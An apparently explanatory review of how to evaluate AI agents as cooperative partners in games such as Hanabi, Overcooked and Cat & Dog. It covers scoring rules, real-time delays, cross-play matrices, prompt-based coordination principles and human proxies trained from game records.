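Under strict scoring, a Hanabi team that loses its third life gets zero, while under partial scoring it keeps the points on the table. Let s be the share of games that a team loses in this way, C its average score in the games it finishes, and F the average number of points on the table when it loses. Then:

strict average = (1 − s) × C

partial average = (1 − s) × C + s × F

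The two averages differ by s × F, so partial scoring does most for teams that lose often but collect many points first.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, show how much this can matter. They compared public records of games between two people, public records of games between a person and an AI, and their own simulations of games between two AIs. All the AIs follow hand-written rules, so none is a language model.

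| | Two people | Person and AI | Two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 425 | 2,040 | 4,900 |
| Games lost on the third life | 20.5% | 57.4% | 26.0% |
| Average score in finished games | 23.3 | 16.9 | 14.5 |
| Average points on the table in lost games | 8.9 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Strict average | 18.5 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Partial average | 20.3 | 12.1 | 11.7 |

Under strict scoring, mixed teams of a person and an AI average 7.2 points (0.426 × 16.9), and teams of two AIs average 10.7 (0.740 × 14.5). Partial scoring adds 4.8 points (0.574 × 8.4) to the mixed teams' average but only 0.9 (0.260 × 3.5) to the AI teams' average. (The totals differ slightly from those in the table because of rounding.) The AI teams therefore lead by 3.5 points under strict scoring (95% interval 1.7 to 5.5) and trail by 0.4 under partial scoring (95% interval from 1.0 ahead to 1.7 behind). The second difference could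 easily be chance, so partial scoring removes the AI teams' advantage but doesn't show that the mixed teams were better.

The reversal also depends on a single agent, Flawed, which plays cards even when they are unlikely to fit. The AI teams lost their third life only in games with Flawed. The 3,600 games without it average about 14.5 under both rules, higher than the mixed teams under either rule. The people also did not play with the same AIs that made up the AI teams, so the table can't show whether a person is a worse partner than a program.

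The scoring rule can change which agent looks like the better partner for people. In the public games, the Intentional agent chose hints to prompt a particular move from the person, and the Full agent also treated the person's hints as suggestions. Teams with Full averaged 18.5 in the games they finished, compared with 16.4 for teams with Intentional. But teams with Full lost their third life in 61% of games, compared with 26% for teams with Intentional, so their strict average was lower, at 7.2 against 12.1.

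According to Fukushima and colleagues, strict scoring is standard for trained agents, while partial scoring is common in studies with people and in some language-model benchmarks. Comparing a language model's partial score with a trained agent's strict score favours the language model. If the evaluator records the points on the table and whether the team lost, anyone can calculate both averages later. But players should know before the game which rule applies, because it changes what they risk. With one life left, a team that makes a risky play can lose all its points under strict scoring, but only the chance to earn more under partial scoring. A partial average from games played under the strict rule therefore doesn't show how people would have played under the partial one.

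### Games that do not wait for the model

In Hanabi, a model that takes four seconds per move makes its partner wait but can play as well as a faster one. In Overcooked, both cooks move at the same time, so the soup may burn before the model responds. An evaluator can pause the game until the model responds to test whether it makes good decisions, but this removes the delays that people would face if they worked with the agent in real time.

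Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, built an agent for a version of Overcooked that runs at about three moves per second and lets the players talk. The agent has three parts:

1. A larger language model (GPT-3.5) interprets the person's requests, checks whether the agent has fulfilled them and writes replies.
2. A smaller, faster model (Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters) chooses the next task, such as chopping lettuce. It works from the person's own words until the larger model has interpreted them.
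3. A hand-written program turns the task into single steps.

To test this design, Liu and colleagues compared the full agent with one that used only the larger model to choose tasks and one that used only the smaller model. Both comparison agents kept the hand-written program. Sixty volunteers, 15 for each of four kitchens, practised with all three agents and then played one scored round with each.

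| Agent | Seconds from request to new task | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model only | 4.16 | 80.9 | 33.0 | 102.4 | 60.8 |
| Smaller model only | 2.30 | 92.5 | 57.7 | 103.8 | 71.2 |
| Full agent | 1.07 | 114.4 | 100.3 | 130.3 | 117.2 |

At three moves per second, an agent misses about 12 moves during a delay of 4.16 seconds. In a separate test, the agent with only the larger model handled ambiguous requests such as "chop one more" 7 times out of 10, the same as the full agent, but took longer. With people, it had the lowest score in every kitchen, and only 27% of its attempts to serve a dish were useful.

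Slowness is probably only part of the reason, because the full agent also used hand-coded estimates of each task's value and the agent with only the larger model did not. To isolate the effect of the delay, an evaluator would have to run the same agent twice, once with the clock running and once with the game waiting for each answer. Even then, a human partner would have more time to think while the game waited. The models are from 2023, so the delays in the table are out of date, but the same comparison would work for newer models.

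*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) uses a later test environment that also keeps running while the agent responds, with each step lasting a quarter of a second. An agent that takes four seconds to respond is therefore 16 steps behind. Separate experiments test whether the agent can keep up in real time, whether it can collaborate, and how it performs alongside a person.

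A real-time score applies to a model on a particular service and connection, because the same model can respond more slowly when its servers are busy. The evaluator should therefore record delays during the test. Real-time play also favours code agents, whose programs can usually choose a move without another call to the model. The evaluator also needs a rule for pauses. In Liu and colleagues' version, people could stop the game to type a message. A model that keeps working during the pause gains thinking time that it wouldn't have had with a spoken request.

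### When the model returns no usable move

A language model sometimes outputs an illegal move or an answer that the software can't read. The game can't continue without a move, so the scaffold has to prompt the model again or substitute a default action.

In a further experiment by Fukushima and colleagues, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-A3B played Hanabi with rule-based partners. When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it discarded a card by default. This happened in 548 of 52,686 moves, or about 1%, but was concentrated in games where Qwen3.6-A3B answered without first writing out its reasoning. In 50 games with a version of Full, that setup needed the default 40 times in 1,023 moves, while the GPT models never needed it.

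A default discard can throw away the only 5 of a colour. The partner doesn't know that the software made the move and may try to work out what it meant. Waiting is a less harmful default in Overcooked, though a cook who stands still in a narrow corridor blocks the other cook.

Ramesh and colleagues had the same problem even though their models chose from a list of legal moves. GPT-4o occasionally returned invalid moves, and some Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models used the wrong format. The researchers recommend asking again until the answer is valid and, if that fails, restoring the game from the moves so far. Repeated requests give an unreliable model extra chances, and in a real-time game they also take time. Default moves are closer to what a partner would experience if the finished agent used the same default, but a score that includes many of them is a weaker measure of the model's strategy.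 A report should therefore give the number of failures for each model, whichever method it uses.

The software should not correct moves that are legal but bad. One model in Ramesh and colleagues' tests played a green 5 when the green stack had only reached 2, with the explanation that this would earn three points. The score should reflect this misunderstanding of the rules.

The game software can depart from the rules too. In Fukushima and colleagues' experiment with language models, a 30-round limit ended 85% of the games while there were still cards in the deck. The average score was 8.8, and the researchers warn against comparing it with scores from full games. The software also accepted 1,131 discards made while the team had all eight information tokens, which the standard rules forbid. The models carried notes on strategy from one game to the next, so 50 games with the same partner were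 not independent tests.

### Settings to report

Other researchers can only repeat or interpret a coordination test if they know the following:

- The exact version of each model, its temperature (which controls how much its answers vary) and its limit on reasoning.
- The full prompts, including any strategy advice, agreed conventions or supplied deductions, and the tasks on which the developers tuned them.
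- What the agent remembers within a game and from one game to the next.
- How many answers the model writes for each move, and how the scaffold chooses among them.
- The team size, who sits in which seat, the number of games and the random seeds that fix the shuffles.
- Every change to the standard rules, including limits on the length of a game.
- The scoring rule and what the players knew about it, with the share of lost games and the points on the table when they ended.
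- Whether the game waits for the model. If it doesn't, the length of a step, the typical and longest delays, and what the agent does while no answer is ready.
- The number of illegal or unreadable answers from each model, the number of repeated requests, and the default action.

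## Testing with copies and with other models

Once the settings are written down, an evaluator can start by pairing agents with software partners, which are always available and cheap. Hayler and colleagues paid about $1,000 in model fees for the experiments described below. The scores are easy to misread, though, because they depend on which agents are paired and which position each one takes.

### How to read a cross-play matrix

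A cross-play matrix has a row for each agent in the first seat and a column for each agent in the second. Each cell holds the average score of that pairing. The diagonal cells are self-play, where an agent plays with itself, and all the others are cross-play. Each pair of different agents has two cells, one for each seating, and its cross-play score is the average of the two.

Hayler and colleagues ran four text agents through Cat & Dog, the game in which Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which one it is. Alice can signal with a light for free or pay 5 points to remove the wall between them. The rows show who played Alice and the columns who played Bob:

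| Alice / Bob | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

DeepSeek V3.2 has the best self-play score, shown on the diagonal, at 7. With Grok 4.5 it scored 6 as Bob and −1 as Alice, an average of 2.5. It averaged 4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and −1 with GPT-5.2, so its average across the other models is 1.8. That average is 2.2 for GPT-5.2, 3.7 for Grok 4.5 and 4.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 therefore have the lowest cross-play averages, although they are the two best models in self-play.

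The full matrix of scores is worth printing because the averages don't show how results differ by role. As Alice, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 5, the reward for removing the wall, with every partner. As Bob, it earned between 2 and 4 with the other models, depending on what Alice chose to do.

Each cell averages only five games, so one wrong guess in place of a right one lowers it by 4 points. If scores of 10 and −10 are about equally likely, the standard error over five games is more than 4 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 100 games. The matrix is useful for learning to read this kind of table, but it is too noisy to rank the four models.

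For code agents, more games are not enough. A program that always reads "light on" as "cat" will do so in every game, so the evaluator needs more programs. Hayler and colleagues had each of five models write six programs. They built six matrices, each with one program per model, played 100 games per pairing and averaged the results. They also paired programs by the same model across matrices, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on. That gives three kinds of score, shown here for Cat & Dog:

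| Model that wrote the programs | One program in both seats | Two programs by this model | Paired with programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |

The middle column measures how consistently one model picks a convention, and the last column measures whether other models pick the same one. A developer who tested GPT-5.2's program only with another program by GPT-5.2 would have seen almost no loss and missed that GPT-5.2 did worst with the other models. Claude Opus 4.5's programs mostly used conflicting conventions. Each figure in the middle column comes from only three pairs of programs, so another three could change it a lot.

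### When a signal is worth the risk

Removing the wall in Cat & Dog guarantees 5 points, while a guess from the light alone wins or loses 10. Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it. If Bob guesses, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This exceeds 5 only if p is above 0.75, so Alice should use the light only if more than three quarters of the partners she might meet share her convention.

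Bob faces a different calculation because it is too late to remove the wall by the time he sees the light. He can end the game for 0.5 points or guess. If q is his probability of guessing correctly, he should guess when 20q − 10 > 0.5, or q > 0.525. A cautious Bob who is less sure than that will end the game, and Alice will get 0.5 points instead of the 5 she could have had.

If one model always turns the light on for a cat and another always turns it on for a dog, each scores 10 with a copy of itself. Together they score −10, whichever one plays Alice, because Bob misreads every signal. The only lower score in this game comes from a wrong guess after Alice has given up points to remove the wall.

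Hayler and colleagues recorded a game of this kind between two text agents. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one meaning over the other and that removing the wall would be safe, but it still signalled, using "on" to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, called it the natural convention for "on" to mean a dog and did not consider ending the game.

To estimate a text agent's policy, the researchers put it in the same situation 100 times and counted its moves. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than choosing the wrong convention. They turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so even a partner who knew their policy perfectly could only guess the animal. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, both far smaller than Qwen3-Max-Thinking, mostly played the best strategy for playing with a stranger, removing the wall as Alice and ending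 the game as Bob when they saw only a light.

### Nine small games

Cat & Dog is one of nine games that Hayler and colleagues used to test the same two-player skills in isolation. The others are:

- Ad-Hoc Conventions, in which a pair plays ten rounds of a similar signalling game and can work out a code from the results. A perfect score is 100, and revealing the answer every time gives 50.
- The same game with permuted signals. Alice presses buttons, and neither player knows which button produces which signal.
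- Tiny Hanabi, in which each player holds one of two cards and the first player's move can tell the second which card it is. The best score is 10, and only one convention achieves it.
- Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where two conventions are equally good and a safe choice pays 8.
- Brittle Bridge, where two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. A collapse costs 1,000 points.
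- Narrow Tunnel, in which the players start at opposite ends and have to swap places past a spot with room for only one.
- Matrix Game, in which one player picks a row and the other a column of a large table, and the cell they land on decides the reward.
- Permuted Levers, in which both players pull one of five identical levers in each of ten rounds and score when they match. Each sees the levers numbered in a different random order.

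The instructions explained how cross-play works and asked the agents to do well at it, so ignorance of the test can't account for the failures. The table gives the share of games that two text agents failed with copies of themselves, and the average scores of code agents written by the five models:

| Game | Failures with a copy: Grok 4.1 Fast / GPT-5.2 | Code agents: one program in both seats | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
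|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 53% / 9% | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% / 16% | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| With permuted signals | 8% / 14% | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% / 10% | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% / 20% | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% / 10% | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% / 2% | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | 34% / 22% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
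| Permuted Levers | 2% / 2% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that both text agents fail too often in seven of the nine games, all except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. Their standard is strict, because they expect a failure rate near zero in such simple games. Even a 4% rate therefore counts against Grok 4.1 Fast in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where it averaged 95.8 points out of 100. The 53% failure rate in Cat & Dog is much more serious. Each model played with copies of itself, so these results don't show how the two models would do with each other.

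Failure rates are useful alongside averages because an average can hide severe failures. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, a pair that always takes the safe choice averages 8, and so does a pair that earns 10 in four games out of five and 0 in the fifth. In Brittle Bridge, a few collapses determine the average.

Code agents generally scored lower with another program than with a copy of themselves, even when the same model wrote both programs. The exceptions were Brittle Bridge and Permuted Levers, where scores rose. In Brittle Bridge, some programs could not cross the bridge even with themselves, so their self-play scores were already very low. In Permuted Levers, self-play scores were probably low because the two copies were too alike. Both follow the same rule, so they can keep missing each other if they switch levers at the same moment and in the same order, whereas a different program breaks the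 pattern.

Self-play scores are harder to interpret for text agents, because copies of the same agent can fail to coordinate just as unfamiliar partners do. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 in Cat & Dog when paired with a copy of itself, so a small difference between its self-play and cross-play scores would not show that it is a good partner.

### How wording changes the convention

The rules and payoffs of Cat & Dog stay the same if the light is red or blue instead of on or off, or if the instructions are in German. A player who reasons from the payoffs alone should therefore act the same way. Hayler and colleagues tried both changes and found that the models acted differently. With red and blue lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game immediately for a single point, and did so even more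 in German.

Some of the conventions arise because many code agents put the options in order and match them by position. One program matches "cat" with "light on" because both come first in its list. Another treats "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so it matches "off", now the first item, with "cat". Both rules seem sensible, but two agents that use different ones lose 10 points a game when they play together. Agents that sort alphabetically can also disagree if they use different languages, because the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes before the word for cat, *Katze*.

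The same habit can also help. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player has actions A, B and C, and the programs independently used A to mean card 1 and C to mean card 2. They scored 9.5 on average with programs by other models. Older methods for zero-shot coordination, which ignore labels, would take the safe 8. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs require the opposite convention, A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs used that convention and others kept to alphabetical order, and the average across models fell to 6.5.

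Another game showed this conflict clearly by offering one lever with a slightly higher reward, 1.01, and another with a big red arrow on it. Either choice works if both players make it, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

If a model consistently treats the same convention as natural, it should do better when told that its partner is the same model. It could then use the light and rely on the copy to interpret it correctly, for 10 points instead of 5. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding a note to the prompt that an identical instance held the other role.

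The models played worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and turned the light on in the rest, for both cats and dogs. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from over 95%. The models were also more likely to guess when playing Bob.

The note made the models act as if p in the calculation above were higher than 0.75, but it didn't raise the real p. A copy can only decode a signal if the sender uses it differently for cats and dogs, and these senders often didn't. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for a cat, and it coordinated with itself without any such note. An evaluator whose prompt tells agents about their partner should therefore also run the games without that line.

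### More reasoning does not reliably help

GPT-5 mini did worse in Cat & Dog when it reasoned more, averaging 3.2 points with low reasoning effort, 1.0 with medium and 0.9 with high. On mathematics problems, by contrast, more reasoning usually helps models. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4, but with standard errors of about 1, the differences could easily be due to chance. Hayler and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that when it was longer, the models more often invented a shared convention and then relied on it.

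Later models showed the opposite tendency. The table gives the share of cases in which each one, as Alice, removed the wall:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Claude Opus 5 changed most, from never removing the wall to removing it in three quarters of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed, and it removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Newer or more capable models therefore don't necessarily play more carefully with strangers. A model that signals consistently can still earn 10 with a copy, so these percentages don't measure scores. The table also doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's signals carried any information.

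In a cross-play test, each agent's name should include its reasoning effort, because Claude Opus 5 would be a very different partner in this game at low effort than at high effort. An evaluator who tests one setting learns little about the other.

### Shared principles in the prompt

In zero-shot coordination, developers share a learning rule. Hayler and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It is a short text about coordination in general, without reference to any game, that independent developers could all put in their prompts.

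They wrote the first version by hand. It instructs the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and gives two checks: whether a different, equivalent convention could replace the signal, and whether two interchangeable players could swap roles. In Cat & Dog, the light fails the first check, so the agent removes the wall. With this text in the prompt, the four models in the matrix at the start of this section scored exactly 5 in all 16 cells. With worked examples of good coordination from three other games instead, two of the 16 cells still had negative averages.

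The text also made text agents fail less often when playing with copies of themselves, in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But fewer failures did not always mean more points. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 95.8 points to exactly 50, and GPT-5.2 from 82.7 to 50. Both agents revealed the answer in every round and never tried to build a code, although they had ten rounds to learn one. The failure rate did not reflect this loss because a game counted as a failure only at 49.5 points or below.

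In Brittle Bridge, the same caution left players waiting for each other at the edge. Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, but its average score improved from −150 to −16 because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse.

Code agents gained less. Across models, their average in Cat & Dog rose from −0.5 to 4.5. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed it fell from 9.5 to 7.1, because the text steered programs away from an alphabetical convention they already shared. The definition does not distinguish arbitrary conventions that are common knowledge from those that are not. Hayler and colleagues say that off-belief learning, a training method that discourages agents from reading conventions into a partner's past moves, would be over-cautious in a similar way. They consider over-caution the lesser evil, which is reasonable when a misunderstanding loses 1,000 points but less so when it loses one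 round in ten.

They also searched automatically for a better text. At each step, a language model proposed changes to the current version, and the search kept a new version if it raised the cross-play scores of programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast in Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. The final text is about two thirds shorter and favours actions that still make sense if the partner interprets the situation in any of several plausible ways. It worked better than the handwritten text when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent with copies of itself, and it modestly raised scores between programs written by different models. Neither text raised the scores of text agents in a small version of Hanabi.

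An evaluator who uses such a definition should test both with and without it. The score with the definition applies only to partners whose developers have adopted the same text, not to human partners, who will not have read it.

### Mixed teams in Hanabi

A result from full Hanabi looks more encouraging. Ramesh and colleagues put one copy of Grok-3-mini in teams of two to five and filled the other seats with o4-mini. With a scaffold in which each model keeps its own notes, all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9 points and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between. Even in five-player teams, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, it added about 1.7 points. Agents trained by self-play had done far worse with partners from other training runs, often scoring close to zero.

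A mixed team can score between the two models' self-play scores and still lose points to misunderstandings. The midpoint for a pair would be about 13.1, so a mixed pair that scored 12 would lie between the two models despite losing about a point this way. To measure such a loss, an evaluator needs a reference score for each team size, such as the average of the two self-play scores weighted by each model's share of the turns. Even this is rough, since a single player can rescue or ruin a game. By this measure the gain of 1.7 is large, because a fifth of the 3.6-point difference would be only 0.7. But that difference is an average over all team sizes and may not hold for teams of five.

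Several differences between the studies could explain why the mixed Hanabi teams did well and the Cat & Dog pairs did not:

- In Cat & Dog, the light means nothing until the players agree on a code. A Hanabi hint always carries some literal information, so a team can collect many points without any convention.
- A misread signal in Cat & Dog ruins the whole game. Ramesh and colleagues used partial scoring, so a team had three lives to lose and kept its points afterwards.
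- The two Hanabi models had the same scaffold, with the same instructions on how to keep notes. Independent developers would probably write different ones.
- Both models were mediocre at Hanabi and had never trained with copies. They had few private conventions to lose, and a better player could help simply by making fewer mistakes.

Hayler and colleagues similarly object that the Hanabi benchmark's strongest agents receive ready-made deductions from the game software, and that teams keep their points after losing the last life. The scoring objection also applies to the mixed teams, but the objection about deductions does not, because the models in those teams had to work everything out themselves.

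The small version of Hanabi mentioned above, with three colours, three ranks and a single life, comes closer to a direct comparison. Hayler and colleagues found that most failures there came from mismatched conventions. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a newly drawn red 1, but the hint also touched an old yellow 1 that the team no longer needed. Many human players follow the convention that every hinted card will be useful later. GPT-5.2 applied this convention to the hint, played the older card and lost the game with zero points. With three lives and partial scoring, the same mistake would have done little harm.

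The two findings are compatible. Clashes of convention happen in Hanabi too, and the rules and scoring determine how much they affect the total score. The mixed-team result also comes from only one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Partners who can talk

In all these games, the players have very few ways to communicate. *The Collaboration Gap* uses mazes to test agents that can write freely to each other in ordinary language. Two agents each receive a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move and have up to 50 turns to talk. Another model then extracts the route from the conversation, and software checks it against the maze.

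The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. It is 1 if the agents solve the maze, 0 if they make no progress, and negative if they end up further from the goal than they started.

As a control that most coordination tests lack, each of the 32 models also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps. The second condition shows whether a model can combine the partial maps. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy than alone, so the loss comes from having to work with a partner, even when the partner is the same model. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row and column, but the second read them as column and row. The mismatch went undetected because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either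 order.

Some of the models also played in mixed pairs, with at least 50 games per pairing, and scores clearly depended on which model spoke first. When o3 opened the conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77, against 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini went first. The opening message seems to set the standard for the conversation. When playing with a copy of itself, o3 began by spelling out a coordinate system, its map and the information it needed. When GPT-4.1-mini opened with something vaguer, o3 partly imitated it and no longer tried to establish the whole map. In a further test, o3 wrote only the first message before a weaker model took over, and this alone raised the scores considerably. When o3 joined later instead, it helped less the longer the two weak models had already been talking.

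Mixed pairs usually did no better than the stronger model with its copy, but they could do worse than either model with its copy. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each scored higher with a copy than with each other, so the interpolation seen in Hanabi is not a general rule for language models. After adjusting for the strength of the models, the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between copies than in mixed pairs. When copies did disagree, they were about as likely as mixed pairs to argue over strategy or the meaning of terms instead of facts.

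In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) had one instance of a model describe two words so that another could tell which was the target. Across seven models and 300 word pairs, signals worked better within a model family than between families. So copies have an advantage even when the signal is free text. An evaluator who wants partners that resemble strangers should include several families and report pairs from the same family separately.

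### From other models to people

No humans played with the models in these experiments, so the results support only indirect conclusions about people. Some of these conclusions are fairly safe. An agent that removes the wall in Cat & Dog will earn 5 with any person who can see a cat and say "cat", because the move needs no shared code. If an agent's programs contradict one another, as Claude Opus 4.5's did, at least some of them will also contradict whatever convention a person has in mind.

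A good cross-play score is much weaker evidence about human partners when it depends on a convention. Programs by different models agreed on A for card 1 and C for card 2 without any help, but people may not find that obvious. Games between models can't measure how many people would, but an evaluator can find out before running a full study by showing the game to a group of people and counting how many would read "light on" as "cat". If 80% do, signalling is worth 20 × 0.8 − 10 = 6 points with them, and an agent that always removes the wall is too cautious. If 60% do, signalling is worth 2 points, and the cautious agent is right.

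Low cross-play scores can also mislead. If most people would pull the lever with the big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 would coordinate with them better than Gemini 3 Pro would, no matter how often it failed with models that choose the lever worth an extra hundredth of a point.

Of these experiments, a game called Hint-Guess comes closest to testing with people. One player, the hinter, knows which card in the partner's hand is the target and shows a card from their own hand as a hint. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, and the guesser has to infer the target by reasoning that the hinter would have shown a matching card for the other option. People in an earlier study averaged 0.75 out of 1, and Hayler and colleagues found that text agents from different companies did about as well with each other. The agents always gave the hint that people favour in three of the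 four types of situation, and did so in 94% of games in the hardest type. Checking whether models and people choose the same signals is more informative about human partners than a cross-play score alone.

How a model coordinates also depends on the scaffold. In the same game, code agents fell back on alphabetical order or the position of the cards, and none of their programs used the reasoning that people apply. Testing a model as a text agent therefore doesn't show a developer how programs written by that model will coordinate with people.

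## Replacing people with trained stand-ins

Testing an agent with people takes a lot of time. In a Hanabi study reported in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played six games over two sessions, two with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. Each agent therefore played only 188 games. The researchers also needed four orders of partners, since practice with one partner can affect play with the next. Anyone who later wants to add a third agent has to recruit new people, who may be better or worse players. Dizdarević and colleagues describe such tests as often costly, inconsistent and hard to repeat.

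A human proxy is a program that learns from records of human play and then plays in place of a person. A simulated user, by contrast, is a language model prompted to play the human's part. A proxy can play thousands of games at the same level of skill, and every developer can test with the same one. In the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built four proxies for Hanabi, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

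### Learning to imitate Hanabi players

The records come from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi together, and cover 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. The players follow the H-Group conventions, which a community of players publishes and teaches (*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, 2026). For example, a player's "chop" is the rightmost card that no hint has touched, which they will normally discard next. A hint that touches several new cards is about only one of them: the chop if the hint includes it, otherwise the leftmost new card. The hint means "play this card" unless it includes the chop, in which case it may instead mean "keep this card".

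The first step in building a proxy is behavioural cloning. For each turn in the records, a neural network receives everything the player had seen and done so far and predicts their next move. Training raises the probability the network assigns to the move the person actually made. Dizdarević and colleagues also shuffle the colours at random so the network learns to treat a red card and a blue card alike.

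A network that predicts moves fairly well can still play badly. People averaged about 23 points in both two-player and three-player games, while the imitation policies, playing with copies of themselves, averaged 19 to 20 with two players and only 5 to 7 with three. One wrong move can lead to a position that is rare in the records, where the network has little to imitate and is likely to go wrong again. Under the challenge's strict scoring, three misplayed cards reduce the score to zero. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, describe the same weakness in their own Hanabi imitation policy, which averaged 19.7, and note that such policies often do worse than the average player they copy.

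### Improving the play without losing the conventions

The second step is reinforcement learning in self-play, starting from the imitation policy. Ordinary self-play would raise the score but let the agent drift towards private conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore add a penalty for leaving the imitation policy. Training minimises

L = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO + λ · D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP)

L_IPPO is the loss used in independent proximal policy optimisation, a standard method. Lowering it makes moves more likely if they earned more points than expected, and a cap limits how much each update can change their probabilities. "Independent" means each player learns from its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment.

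The penalty compares the imitation policy π_BC with the proxy π_HP. For a player who has observed the history τ, it is

D_KL = Σₐ π_BC(a | τ) · ln [π_BC(a | τ) / π_HP(a | τ)]

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. It is zero if the two policies give every move the same probability. Suppose the imitation policy plays a card with probability 0.8 and gives a hint with probability 0.2. A proxy that plays the card with probability 0.9 has a penalty of 0.04, while one that reverses the original probabilities has a penalty of 0.83. The penalty is especially large when the proxy almost never makes a move that people often make.

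The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the penalty counts. In a separate two-player experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues trained otherwise identical agents with different weights and had each play 5,000 games with a copy:

| λ | Perfect games | Games that scored zero | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
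| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The imitation policy predicted 67.4% of the moves. Without a penalty, the agent scored much better with copies of itself than the imitation policy did with its own copies, but the agent and the imitation policy coordinated poorly with each other. With a penalty weight of 0.70, the agent stayed so close to the imitation policy that it kept some of that policy's tendency to lose games. The final proxies use penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.3 for two players and 0.1 and 0.15 for three.

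### Checking that the proxies resemble people

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies' scores and their predictions of human moves in games held back from training. Where two figures appear, they refer to the two separate policies:

| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the people | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Imitation policies with copies | 19.6 and 19.0 | 5.2 and 7.3 |
| Proxies with copies | 22.6 and 23.0 | 20.9 and 21.2 |
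| Zero scores, imitation policies | 11.4% and 17.7% | 75.8% and 66.0% |
| Zero scores, proxies | 0.10% and 0.04% | 0.34% and 0.20% |
| Human moves predicted, imitation policies (average) | 67% | 51% |
| Human moves predicted, proxies (average) | 63% | 44% |

The two-player proxies play almost as well as the people, while the three-player proxies score about two points lower. The second step made both kinds slightly worse at predicting human moves, but several moves can be reasonable in one position. For the two-player proxies, the person's move was among the two most likely predictions 82% of the time and among the top four 95% of the time.

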